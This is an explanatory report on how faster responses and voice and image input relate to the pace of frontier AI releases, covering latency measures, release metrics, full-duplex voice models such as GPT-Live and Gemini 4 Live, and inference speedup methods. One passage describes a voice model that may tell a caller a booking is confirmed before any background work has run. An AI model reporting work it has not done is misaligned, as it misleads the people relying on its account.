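# How Faster Responses and Multimodal Input Affect the Pace of Frontier AI Deployment

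## What do response speed, multimodal input and deployment pace mean?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most people use these models through a product such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Software developers use them through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. ChatGPT accepted only typed text when it launched in late 2022. By 2026 the leading products could hold a spoken conversation, interpret a photograph and begin a reply in a fraction of a second. Their makers were releasing new models every few weeks.

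Two kinds of speed are mixed together in that description. One is how fast a product answers. The other is deployment pace, meaning how quickly new model capabilities reach users. Either can change while the other stands still. When OpenAI released its model GPT-4o in May 2024, it ran twice as fast as the earlier GPT-4 Turbo at half the price, but on English text and code it only matched the older model, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). Somebody typing questions in English got roughly the same answers, sooner. (People who wrote in other languages, or who used images, did get something better.)

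New capabilities can also come with slower responses. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer. They need more computation for each question but solve harder problems, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models offer a "max" setting that allows more time to reason, check and revise, as Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026) reported.

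### How a product answers

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units that are often a piece of a word. For the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI counted the tokens in a two-sentence greeting in 20 languages, before and after a change in how its models split up text. The count fell from 27 to 24 in English and from 145 to 33 in Gujarati. A model normally writes its tokens one after another, so Gujarati speakers gained far more speed from this change than English speakers. Sound and images can also become tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open multimodal model, describes separate tokenization methods for images and audio.

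Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. When a person asks a chatbot to plan a trip, for instance, the model draws on what it learned in training about geography, transport and food. The first and largest part of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and a developer does it once per model. Inference takes far less computation each time, but every question from every user requires more of it.

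Response time is the delay between the end of a user's input and the start of the answer. OpenAI reported an average of about a third of a second for GPT-4o in spoken conversation. Engineers usually measure something close to response time, called "time to first token". *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, includes in this measure the trip across the network, login checks, time in a queue, and "prefill", the computation in which the model processes the input. Prefill accounts for most of the wait when a short question goes to a quiet server, but the queue may account for most of it when the server is busy. The same model can therefore respond faster at some times of day than at others, and attaching a long document slows it at any time.

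Output speed is the number of tokens per second a model produces for one user once it has started, which the user sees as how fast text appears on the screen. An answer of N tokens takes R + N/S seconds in total, where R is the response time in seconds and S is the output speed in tokens per second. For example, with a response time of 2 seconds and an output speed of 100 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes 5 seconds.

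Reasoning systems complicate this because their first tokens are working notes that the user may never see. At 100 tokens per second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning add 20 seconds before the first word of the answer, so a higher output speed also shortens the response time. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis therefore reports a separate "time to first answer token", which includes the time spent on reasoning.

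Published speed figures also depend on when timing starts. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard* describes output speed as tokens per second after the first piece of the response arrives. Under the newer rules in the company's *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, timing has started at the request since 3 November 2026. The five-second answer above scores 100 tokens per second under the first definition and 60 under the second.

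A multimodal model can take in, and sometimes produce, more than one kind of data. A person who points a phone at a leaking tap and asks aloud which part to buy is giving multimodal input. A product may not offer everything its underlying model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model that processes text, images and audio, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. A developer can leave one of a model's abilities switched off in the product for months.

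### From the end of training to the user

The first stage of training, pre-training, produces a base model with broad knowledge but unpolished behavior. Post-training then refines the model using selected examples and rewards for good outputs. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so training has no precise end date, and the end of pre-training is a clearer marker.

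Next, or at the same time, the developer's own staff begin to use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have gone through this stage, and some models are never released externally. Developers can also keep a strong model internal while they release others. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* gives the example of OpenAI, which released GPT-5 in August 2025 while holding back, for months, another model that had reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

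Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers whether companies would release future models that could do AI research themselves. Of the 20 who took a clear position, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason for keeping them internal, given in 12 interviews, was that release would help competitors. Another, given in ten, was that chips serving customers cannot also be used for the company's own research. Researchers in ten interviews said the need for money from customers and investors would favor release. These are guesses about models that did not exist at the time of the interviews, but the same considerations also apply, though less strongly, to ordinary releases.

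Safety tests overlap with all of this. Staff and outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities and for ways around the safeguards, and the developer publishes the results in a system card. The test window is the time an outside evaluator gets with a model before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that companies give this access voluntarily, so the window depends largely on their goodwill. Safety work can take months, and OpenAI said it spent six on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 in 2023.

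Some models then go through a limited preview, a release to a few chosen customers or partners. GPT-5.6 went to a "small group of trusted partners" in late June 2026 (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*). OpenAI released it generally on 9 July, after a delay the US government had requested over cybersecurity concerns. The rollout to ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding product Codex and the API began that day and continued over the next 24 hours.

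Many users still have to wait for some features after a model's general release. GPT-4o's text and image abilities started to reach free and paying ChatGPT users on launch day. OpenAI planned to release the new voice mode weeks later, starting with paying subscribers, and to give a few trusted partners access to the model's audio abilities in the API.

Voice users in particular have waited for newer models. ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model until July 2026, according to software developer Simon Willison's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). People who talked to ChatGPT were therefore using technology about two years older than people who typed. Its replacement, GPT-Live, came out worldwide on 8 July, with the full version as the default for paying users and a "mini" version for free users, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). Outside developers got the full version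 on 10 September, two months after the public, when OpenAI published *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

### Measuring deployment pace

Three measures describe different parts of deployment. Release lag is the time between the end of a model's training and its general release. Release interval is the time between consecutive model releases, for one developer or several counted together. Breadth of access covers who can use the model, in which countries, and through which products.

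Each measure has weaknesses. Outsiders can rarely see when training ended, so release lag often rests on a developer's remarks. Release interval depends on which developers are included and what counts as one release. In 2026 the interval was 19 days for OpenAI and Anthropic together, and about six days with ten Chinese developers added, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). GPT-5.6 arrived as three models on one day, the flagship Sol, the mid-range Terra and the fast, cheap Luna, which could be counted as one release or three.

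Breadth of access is the hardest to quantify. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes recording four dates for each model: when it was announced, when it became available as an online service, when its weights (the files that let others run it themselves) became available, and when particular groups actually deployed it. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and opened online access on 16 July 2026, then released the weights eleven days later. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips to run the model, so their release changed little for most people.

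Having access to a new model is also different from using it. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that among developers on the web platform Vercel, models had a "half-life" of six weeks and most AI traffic ran on models less than two months old. Professional software teams like these can often switch models by editing a line of code, but a hospital or a school would presumably take longer.

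An invented model, Alder, shows how the three measures can disagree. Its developer released an earlier model on 1 July 2025, and then two versions of Alder:

| | Alder 1 | Alder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | 1 September 2025 | 1 October 2025 |
| General release | 1 December 2025 | 1 March 2026 |
| Release lag | 91 days | 151 days |
| Interval since previous release | 153 days | 90 days |
| Access on release day | Free and paying users worldwide, text and voice | Paying users in the US, text only |

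The developer sped up a great deal when measured by release interval but slowed down when measured by release lag, and fewer people got the second model. The two measures can move in opposite directions because a developer can prepare several models at once, so releases can come more often even if each model takes longer to reach release.

Now suppose that on 1 April 2026 the developer adds Alder 2 Swift, which is no better than Alder 2 at any task but answers three times as fast and is cheap enough to offer free worldwide. The release interval drops to 31 days, although the new model adds no capabilities. Free users, however, gain abilities that only American subscribers had the day before. They have waited 182 days since training ended, which is longer than the official release lag of 151 days.

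### How the two kinds of speed might be linked

Alder 2 Swift is a case where faster answers go along with wider access. Whether real products work that way is a question of evidence. The possible links are these:

- Speed may lower cost and so widen access. If a model answers faster because each answer takes less computation, each answer is also cheaper, and the developer can afford to serve people who pay nothing. OpenAI credited two years of efficiency work when it made GPT-4o available to free users.
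- Speed and voice may raise demand. A quick spoken assistant is useful on a commute or in a kitchen, where typing is awkward. More than 150 million people a week were using features such as voice and dictation in ChatGPT by July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Demand gives a developer reason to release the next model, though it also ties up chips.
- New types of input and output may add testing work and legal questions, and so delay a release or narrow it. OpenAI held back GPT-4o's audio at launch to finish safety and technical work, and it built new audio tests for GPT-Live. Whose voice a model may imitate is a question that a text-only product never raises.
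- Competition may drive both. In one week of September 2026 Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models. Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, put the rush down to a fight for shares of customers' budgets, in CNBC reporting relayed by IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). A company in that fight has reason to make its product answer faster and also to release sooner, in which case the two would rise together even if neither caused the other.

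## How did conversation by voice and image become fast?

When two people talk, the silence between one speaker and the next lasts about a fifth of a second. OpenAI cited *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) when it described GPT-4o's response time as similar to a human's. That study used video recordings of ordinary conversation to time how quickly people answered yes-or-no questions in ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, with Japanese speakers quickest at 7 and Danish speakers slowest at 469, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld later found an average of only 59 milliseconds across 24 languages, as *Human turn-taking development* reports.

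People reply too quickly in conversation to be waiting for silence before they plan what to say. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, point out that people need more than 600 milliseconds to prepare a single word. They must therefore plan a reply, and predict when the other person will finish, while that person is still talking. Someone who only reacted to silence would need about 200 milliseconds to notice it and another 350 to choose between two ready-made answers, for a total of 550. In real conversation, 70 to 82% of replies come within 500 milliseconds.

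In experiments, listeners also took a gap of 600 milliseconds or more as a sign that an unwelcome answer was coming. Those experiments were about people, but users may well think a voice assistant is reluctant or broken if it goes quiet for several seconds.

### A chain of three models

ChatGPT's first voice mode passed every question through three models. A speech recognition model transcribed the question, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 generated a written reply, and a speech synthesis model converted the reply to speech. OpenAI reported that users waited an average of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. It described both speech models as simple, so most of the extra 2.6 seconds presumably came from GPT-4.

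Each handoff between models adds delay. In the simplest version of this design, each model has to finish before the next can start, so the user waits for the whole transcription and the whole written reply before hearing a word. Developers can overlap the stages, for example by sending the first sentence to the speech synthesizer while the language model is still writing the second, but then they have to coordinate the stages themselves. If the user interrupts, the software must stop the audio, discard the unspoken text and keep track of how much the user heard. One company that builds voice agents for patients told OpenAI that it removed 23,000 lines of code when it replaced its chain of models with GPT-Live.

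The chain also loses information, because a transcript leaves out most of what a voice conveys besides words. "I'm fine" is the same text whether the speaker is cheerful or in tears. GPT-4 received no tone of voice or background noise, and it could not tell several speakers apart. Because it output only text, it could not produce laughter, singing or an emotional tone of voice.

### One model that takes turns

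With GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced the three models with one. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes GPT-4o as an "autoregressive omni model", meaning a single neural network that generates its output piece by piece and handles text, images and sound. GPT-4o responded to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, and in as little as 232. Its average was about a seventeenth of the wait with GPT-4, and fell between the average human response time and the Danish average.

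For one network to work with speech, the sound has to be converted into tokens. OpenAI has disclosed little about how GPT-4o does this, but open models show how it can work. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes Moshi, a voice model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024. Moshi uses a component called a codec to cut incoming sound into 80-millisecond slices and represent each slice with several numerical codes. The first code roughly matches the sound, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error.

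The codes add up to 1,100 bits per second. Speech at 150 words a minute takes about 120 bits per second as plain text. The codes therefore carry about nine times as many bits, which leaves room for pitch, pace, the character of the voice and background noise. The model receives this information but still has to learn to use it.

*On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) reports that Moshi's developers trained its language model first on text, then on predicting speech and text tokens together, and finally on conversations. The survey also shows that merging the models does not by itself remove the wait. SpeechGPT, for example, writes its text reply before producing the speech. Mini-Omni and LLaMA-Omni generate text and speech on separate channels, with the speech only slightly behind, so the user can start listening much sooner.

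Images can go through a similar process. A common method divides a picture into a grid of small squares and turns each square into tokens that also record its position. If someone photographs a restaurant bill and asks aloud who had the expensive dessert, a program that only extracts text might return a list of dishes followed by a list of prices, with nothing to connect them. A multimodal model also receives the layout, so it can match each price to the dish on the same line and read the initials written in the margin. The same network processes the spoken question and the picture, so no separate program has to turn either into text first.

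GPT-4o's voice mode still worked in turns, however, and it could not start replying until the software had determined that the user was finished. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, a guide for developers, describes two ways to do this. The software can wait for a period of silence, which OpenAI sets at 500 milliseconds in its example settings, or estimate from the words whether the user has finished speaking.

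Silence is a poor signal that a speaker has finished. Levinson and Torreira cite measurements in which people paused about 140 milliseconds longer within their own speech than between speakers. If a developer sets a short silence threshold, the product interrupts people who are thinking, but a long threshold delays every reply. Background noise can also trigger a reply at the wrong moment.

The published average of 320 milliseconds is also too short to include a 500-millisecond wait for silence. OpenAI did not say in its announcement when it started timing. If the average leaves out the wait for silence, users with a setting like the one in the guide would have experienced a gap of about 800 milliseconds.

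### Models that listen while they speak

A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time, so it doesn't have to wait for its turn. Every 80 milliseconds, Moshi takes in the next slice of the user's audio stream and produces the next slice of its own, which is often silence. It predicts the text of its words just ahead of the sound, which improves the quality of what it says. Its delay is two steps, or 160 milliseconds, in theory and about 200 milliseconds in practice. *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, compares this with a typical delay of 230 milliseconds in conversation between people.

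GPT-Live, which took over ChatGPT's voice mode in July 2026, brought the full-duplex design to a mass audience. OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* explains that audio streams into the model and speech streams out, with no separate turn detector. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool such as web search.

If a user says "Remind me to call" and then pauses for a second to remember a name, a silence detector set at 500 milliseconds would end the turn, and the product would ask whom to call. GPT-Live can stay quiet or murmur "mhmm", then reassess a fraction of a second later. Mistakes are also less disruptive because the model still listens while it talks and can stop. According to OpenAI, the language-tutoring company Speak found that GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems.

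GPT-Live gained this fluency but launched without some of the older product's visual abilities. It accepted uploaded images but not live video or screen sharing, so ChatGPT users who wanted to talk about what their camera showed had to switch back to an older voice mode. The version for outside developers takes only audio and text, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*.

### Handing hard questions to a stronger model

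Strong reasoning often needs a long, orderly series of steps, which is hard to sustain in full-duplex conversation because the model must keep deciding from half-finished sentences whether to speak. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that full-duplex models do substantially worse on tests of reasoning and instruction following. It proposes a training method called DuplexPO, which rewards the model only for its decisions about when to speak, so that the training leaves its other abilities intact.

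OpenAI chose delegation, in which the fast conversational model passes a hard request to a stronger model and keeps talking. Several earlier systems split the work similarly. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, mentions Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, which pairs a "thinker" that generates text with a "talker" that generates speech.

At launch, the stronger model in ChatGPT was GPT-5.5. Users of the full version could choose between Instant, which called a quick variant of GPT-5.5, and two slower settings, which called its reasoning variant. GPT-Live mini could call only the quick variant.

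When a request needs search, reasoning or a tool, GPT-Live hands it over by generating a special token that starts the background work. It can then tell the user that it is checking, chat about something else, and relay the result once it arrives. OpenAI warns developers that a phrase such as "I'm checking that" does not confirm that any work has begun. It advises them to make GPT-Live wait for the background result before stating a price or confirming a booking. Otherwise, GPT-Live might tell a caller that a table is reserved when no program has contacted the restaurant.

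In the September 2026 developer version, the background model can be OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or another company's model. A developer might choose the lighter Luna for order updates and Astra for complicated complaints. OpenAI charges five cents a minute for the voice layer and bills the background work separately. Because the layers are separate, OpenAI can give voice users a newer background model without rebuilding the voice model.

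Delegation can bring back the transcript problem, though. Pipecat, a framework for building voice agents, sends the background model a transcript of everything since the last handover, because GPT-Live signals a handover without naming the task. The background model has to work out the request from the text, and it would read "I'm fine" without any sign that the speaker was crying. GPT-Live did receive the sound and relays the answer in its own words, so it can still soften the delivery, but the background model reasons without the sound. In ChatGPT, the two models share the conversation's context, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, but that context may or may not include the sound.

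### Where the time goes in one spoken question

The table below gives an illustrative budget, in milliseconds, for a short question such as how to get red wine out of a wool sweater. The 500 milliseconds of silence come from OpenAI's example settings. The other figures are invented but plausible.

| Stage | Chain of three models | Single model that takes turns | Full-duplex model |
|---|---|---|---|
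| Establishing that the user has finished | 500 | 500 | 160 |
| Transcribing the question | 300 | – | – |
| Producing the reply, or its first sound | 1,700 | 300 | 80 |
| Turning text into speech | 400 | – | – |
| Network | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Silence before the user hears anything** | **3,000** | **900** | **340** |

The language model's 1,700 milliseconds in the chain consist of 500 before its first token and 1,200 to generate a 60-token reply at 50 tokens per second. If the developer lets the speech synthesizer start after a first sentence of 20 tokens, the 1,200 falls to 400 and the total delay to 2,200. The single model has no transcription or synthesis stage, and its longest delay is the wait for silence. The full-duplex model saves time mostly on that wait.

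Suppose the user asks which nearby dry cleaner is open, and the full-duplex model passes the question to a stronger model that needs six seconds to search the web. The full-duplex model can say "let me look" after 340 milliseconds, but the answer still takes more than six seconds. Delegation makes the wait more pleasant but not much shorter. A company that reports only the time to the first sound would leave out the longer wait for the answer.

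### OpenAI's tests of GPT-Live

At the July launch, OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with Advanced Voice Mode, the GPT-4o-era product it replaced. Human raters judged matched conversations of five to ten minutes on points such as turn-taking, interruptions and flow. They preferred the full version of GPT-Live 75.7% of the time and the mini version 69.2%, as *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports. OpenAI also ran two standard tests of knowledge and research:

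| Test | GPT-Live, high reasoning setting | Advanced Voice Mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (expert-level science questions) | 84.2% | 45.3% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) | 75.2% | 0.7% |

These two results mainly measure delegation. GPT-Live had GPT-5.5's reasoning variant working in the background, while the old voice mode worked alone. OpenAI says the GPT-Live models are less capable than that variant on several tests of intelligence, so GPT-5.5 presumably accounts for much of the science score. GPT-Live also beat the old voice mode in a test of telephone support for telecom customers, in which a program built on OpenAI's own reasoning models played the customer.

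The raters' preferences are better evidence about conversation itself. But OpenAI designed the test, and a win over a two-year-old product shows little about how GPT-Live would compare with a competitor's product. OpenAI also published no response times in July, so its launch figures don't show whether GPT-Live starts answering sooner than GPT-4o did.

In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-Live scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1, one of its earlier voice models for developers, on Full Duplex Bench, which tests pauses, interruptions and turn-taking. It also reported large gains in how quickly GPT-Live took its turn. With GPT-6 Astra in the background, GPT-Live also ranked first on Tau3, a set of spoken customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecom companies. Unlike the first comparison, that ranking includes rivals, but the score depends on both models, so a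 developer who chose a cheaper background model might not get the same result.

### Google's Gemini 4 Live

Google released its own new voice model, Gemini 4 Live, on 2 December 2026. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced faster audio, more than 2,000 voices and "proactive video". The previous version, Gemini 3.8 Live, had come out only in September. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google cut the response time by more than a factor of three. *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (TestingCatalog, 2026) puts the time to first audio at 0.39 seconds, down from just over a second. The companion translation model starts speaking in less than two seconds, compared with more than three for its predecessor.

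Like GPT-Live, Gemini 4 Live acknowledges the user immediately when a request needs several tools, and keeps talking while the tools run. It does more with images than GPT-Live, because it can watch a camera feed or shared screen and speak up when something changes. Aira, a company that connects blind and low-vision people with human interpreters who describe their surroundings, is testing a prototype.

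The threefold gain is a comparison with Google's own previous model. OpenAI had given a slightly shorter average, 0.32 seconds, for GPT-4o in May 2024. The two companies may not have timed the same thing, so we cannot use these numbers to rank the products. Still, the best voice products do not appear to have become much quicker to start speaking in two and a half years. The larger improvements seem to be in how well the products handle interruptions and how much they can do while the conversation continues.

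More thinking can still mean a longer wait. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reported that Artificial Analysis had tested that earlier Google model on spoken reasoning problems. The model scored 95.9% and responded in 2.98 seconds at its high thinking setting, compared with 70.5% and 0.96 seconds at the minimal setting. For Gemini 4 Live, Google advertised a score of 79.6% on a test of voice agents, up from 65.1% for Gemini 3.8 Live. Google chief executive Sundar Pichai said that score used high thinking but gave no thinking level for the 0.39-second response time, so users who want the better answers may have to wait longer.

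## How are large models made to answer faster?

When a voice product passes a hard question to a stronger model, the user's wait depends mainly on how fast that model runs. The model first processes the prompt (prefill), which mainly affects the response time, and then writes the answer (decoding), which determines the output speed.

Processing the prompt and generating the output are limited by different parts of the hardware. The input tokens are all available from the start, so a chip can process thousands of them in parallel, and a long prompt uses up its capacity for arithmetic. During output generation, or decoding, the model can't produce a token until it has produced the one before it. The chip does little arithmetic per token and mostly waits for data to arrive from memory. A method that speeds up one stage may therefore do nothing for the other. For example, Anthropic's developer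 guide *Fast mode* describes a setting that provides up to 2.5 times the usual output speed but no comparable gain in time to first token.

### Reading the input

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, measured in 2026 how time to first token grows with the length of a prompt. It sent text prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to four models, with reasoning switched off, and asked for a one-word reply. The models had almost nothing to write, so prefill made up most of the wait on the longest prompts. Epoch AI then fitted a curve to the timings:

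wait = α + βx + γx²

Here x is the prompt length in millions of tokens, α is a fixed delay, β covers work that grows in step with length, and γ covers work that grows with its square. The fitted curves give these waits in seconds:

| Model | 50,000-token prompt | 850,000-token prompt | Added by 10,000 more tokens at 100,000 | Added by 10,000 more tokens at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.9 | 11.2 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
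| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2 | 18.0 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7 | 20.1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

For the two OpenAI models, each extra page added more time as the prompt got longer. The likely cause is attention, the operation in which a model relates each token to the tokens before it. If every token attends to all earlier ones, doubling a document's length roughly quadruples the number of token pairs. For the Claude models, each extra page added about the same amount of time, although Opus 5's timings were too noisy to confirm this.

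Epoch AI infers from this that Anthropic relies less on full attention. The open models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use full attention in only one of every four layers and "linear" attention, which takes less computation, in the other three. This cuts the quadratic part of the computation to a quarter. In other models, most tokens attend only to a fixed window of recent text. These shortcuts can make a model worse at connecting distant passages.

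A change that speeds up responses to long prompts can slow down responses to short ones. GPT-6.1 Sol took 2.3 seconds on a 50,000-token prompt, a second longer than GPT-6 Sol, but on an 850,000-token prompt it took 15.1 seconds, compared with 17.4 for GPT-6 Sol.

Epoch AI tested only text, but images and sound also lengthen prefill because they often become many tokens. At Moshi's rate of one slice every 80 milliseconds, an hour of recorded speech becomes 45,000 slices. A transcript of the same hour, at 150 words a minute, would be about 12,000 tokens. If a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's curve took as long to process a slice of sound as a text token, the recording would add about 0.54 seconds to the wait and the transcript about 0.14 seconds. An hour of video, at one frame per second and an assumed 250 tokens per frame, would come to 900,000 tokens and mean a wait of about 19 seconds.

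Those waits apply to uploaded files. In a live conversation, the model can process sound as it arrives, so only the last fraction of a second is left to process when the user stops talking.

Developers can also avoid repeating prefill by caching its results. For example, if a company's support assistant uses the same long manual for every customer, the provider can store the results of processing the manual and reuse them. OpenAI keeps such results for at least 30 minutes for its GPT-5.6 models and charges a tenth of the normal input price to reuse them, according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

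Some of the wait comes from the network connection and serving software rather than the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports that OpenAI halved the time to first token in Codex, partly by keeping one connection open between the user's computer and the server. The company also rewrote parts of its serving software.

### Why writing is slow

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, stores these weights in memory separate from its processing cores. For every token the model writes, the chip has to fetch the active weights (those the token uses) from memory.

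Suppose a model has 100 gigabytes of active weights and the chip's memory delivers 8 terabytes per second. Reading the weights once, as the chip must for each token, takes 100 ÷ 8,000 = 0.0125 seconds, so the chip can generate at most 80 tokens per second for one user. A 300-token answer takes at least 3.75 seconds. Faster processing cores wouldn't help, because they would sit idle longer until the next batch of weights arrived.

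Splitting the model across several chips helps, up to a point. Eight chips can each read an eighth of the weights at the same time, which raises the ceiling to 640 tokens per second. But the chips have to exchange results at every layer before any of them can continue. With 100 layers and 20 microseconds per exchange, this adds 2 milliseconds per token and lowers the ceiling to about 280 tokens per second.

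With 64 chips, reading takes 0.2 milliseconds. But if coordinating so many chips doubles the time per exchange, the ceiling drops to about 240, which is lower than with eight chips. The exchange times here are invented. Cerebras (2026), which sells an alternative to GPUs, also describes a point beyond which adding hardware makes a single answer slower.

### Ways to write faster

The simplest way to get faster answers is to use a smaller model. With 10 gigabytes of weights instead of 100, the single chip could reach 800 tokens per second. Developers often make small models by distillation, training them to imitate the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model usually does better than a small model trained without distillation, but it tends to fall short of the larger model on hard or unusual tasks.

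A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Its layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. A 400-gigabyte model with 100 gigabytes active can therefore write about as fast as an ordinary 100-gigabyte model. The developer still has to pay for enough memory to hold all 400 gigabytes. When the chip serves many people at once, their tokens use different experts, so the chip reads much more than 100 gigabytes of weights per step.

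Developers can also store each weight less precisely. If the 100 gigabytes use 16 bits per weight, switching to 8 bits halves the data and doubles the ceiling to 160 tokens per second, and switching to 4 bits doubles it again. Rounding the weights introduces errors, which may be negligible at 8 bits but become harder to control below that.

Willison (2026) describes an extreme version of this approach in *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”*. The startup Taalas built a chip around one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and reached 17,000 tokens per second. The chip came out in February 2026, but the model dated from July 2024, so in this case speed and new capabilities did not arrive together.

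#### Serving fewer people at once

Providers normally process many users' requests in a batch, so that the chip reads the model's weights once to generate a token for each request. Larger batches lower the cost per token but slow every response, partly because the chip also has to read stored data about each conversation.

Suppose this data takes 2 gigabytes per user. With 50 users, the chip reads 200 gigabytes per step and generates 40 tokens per second for each user, or 2,000 in total. With five users, it reads 110 gigabytes per step and generates 73 tokens per second for each user, or 364 in total. Each user's text appears 1.8 times as fast, but each token takes 5.5 times as much chip time.

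This trade-off probably explains much of what providers charge for speed, since they can offer the same model at several speeds without retraining it. OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra* lists slower processing at half the standard price and fast mode at double, so a token costs four times as much in fast mode as it does with slower processing. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, fast mode runs up to 2.5 times as fast as standard.

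#### Chips with memory beside the cores

Manufacturers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into many chips. Cerebras uses the whole wafer as one chip, the WSE-3, and spreads 44 gigabytes of memory among the chip's 900,000 processing cores. The memory's combined bandwidth is 21 petabytes per second, more than 2,600 times the 8 terabytes per second in the example above.

The weakness is memory capacity, since the 100-gigabyte model would need three wafers for its weights alone. Cerebras handles large models by giving each wafer a run of consecutive layers, so that only intermediate results travel between wafers. When OpenAI launched its first model on Cerebras hardware, it still described GPUs as the cheapest source of tokens for broad use.

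#### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding relies on a model's ability to process many tokens in parallel, even though it generates them one at a time. A small, fast draft model proposes the next k tokens. The large model then checks all of them in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and generates the next token itself.

If each guess has the same probability a of passing, independently of the others, the large model always yields one token per pass, a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on. The expected number is

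1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − a)

For a = 0.8 and k = 4, this comes to about 3.4 tokens per pass. The draft model takes time too. If each guess takes 5% as long as a full pass, four guesses add 20%, and generation is 2.8 times as fast overall. That would raise the example from 80 tokens per second to about 224.

With the right acceptance rule, the output has the same probabilities as if the large model had written every token itself, so quality does not drop. The speedup depends on the text. Repetitive code is easy to guess, but at a = 0.5 the same setup yields only 1.9 tokens per pass. The method also does extra arithmetic for guesses that the large model rejects. This adds little time on a chip that is waiting for memory, but much more on one already busy with a large batch.

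Diffusion language models start from a blank or scrambled passage and fill in many tokens at each of several steps, instead of writing in order. Willison recorded 857 tokens per second from Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion in May 2025, and at least 500 from an open successor, DiffusionGemma, in June 2026.

A model can also finish sooner by writing less. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash uses 17% fewer output tokens than its predecessor. At the same output speed, writing those tokens takes 17% less time.

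### Fast products released in 2026

Anthropic launched a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 on 7 February. It ran the same model 2.5 times as fast for six times the price, or $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. Anthropic recommended it for live debugging and quick code changes, and the standard speed for long unattended jobs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. The company describes the method only as a faster inference configuration. Smaller batches would be consistent with the price, since in the example above they made each token 5.5 times as expensive for a much smaller gain in speed.

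The premium has since shrunk. Fast output from Opus 5 costs $50 per million tokens, twice the standard $25. By the end of the year, Anthropic had extended fast mode to its strongest public model, Fable 5.2, at $80 per million tokens, according to the Chinese version of its guide, *快速模式*. Opus 4.6 now runs only at standard speed.

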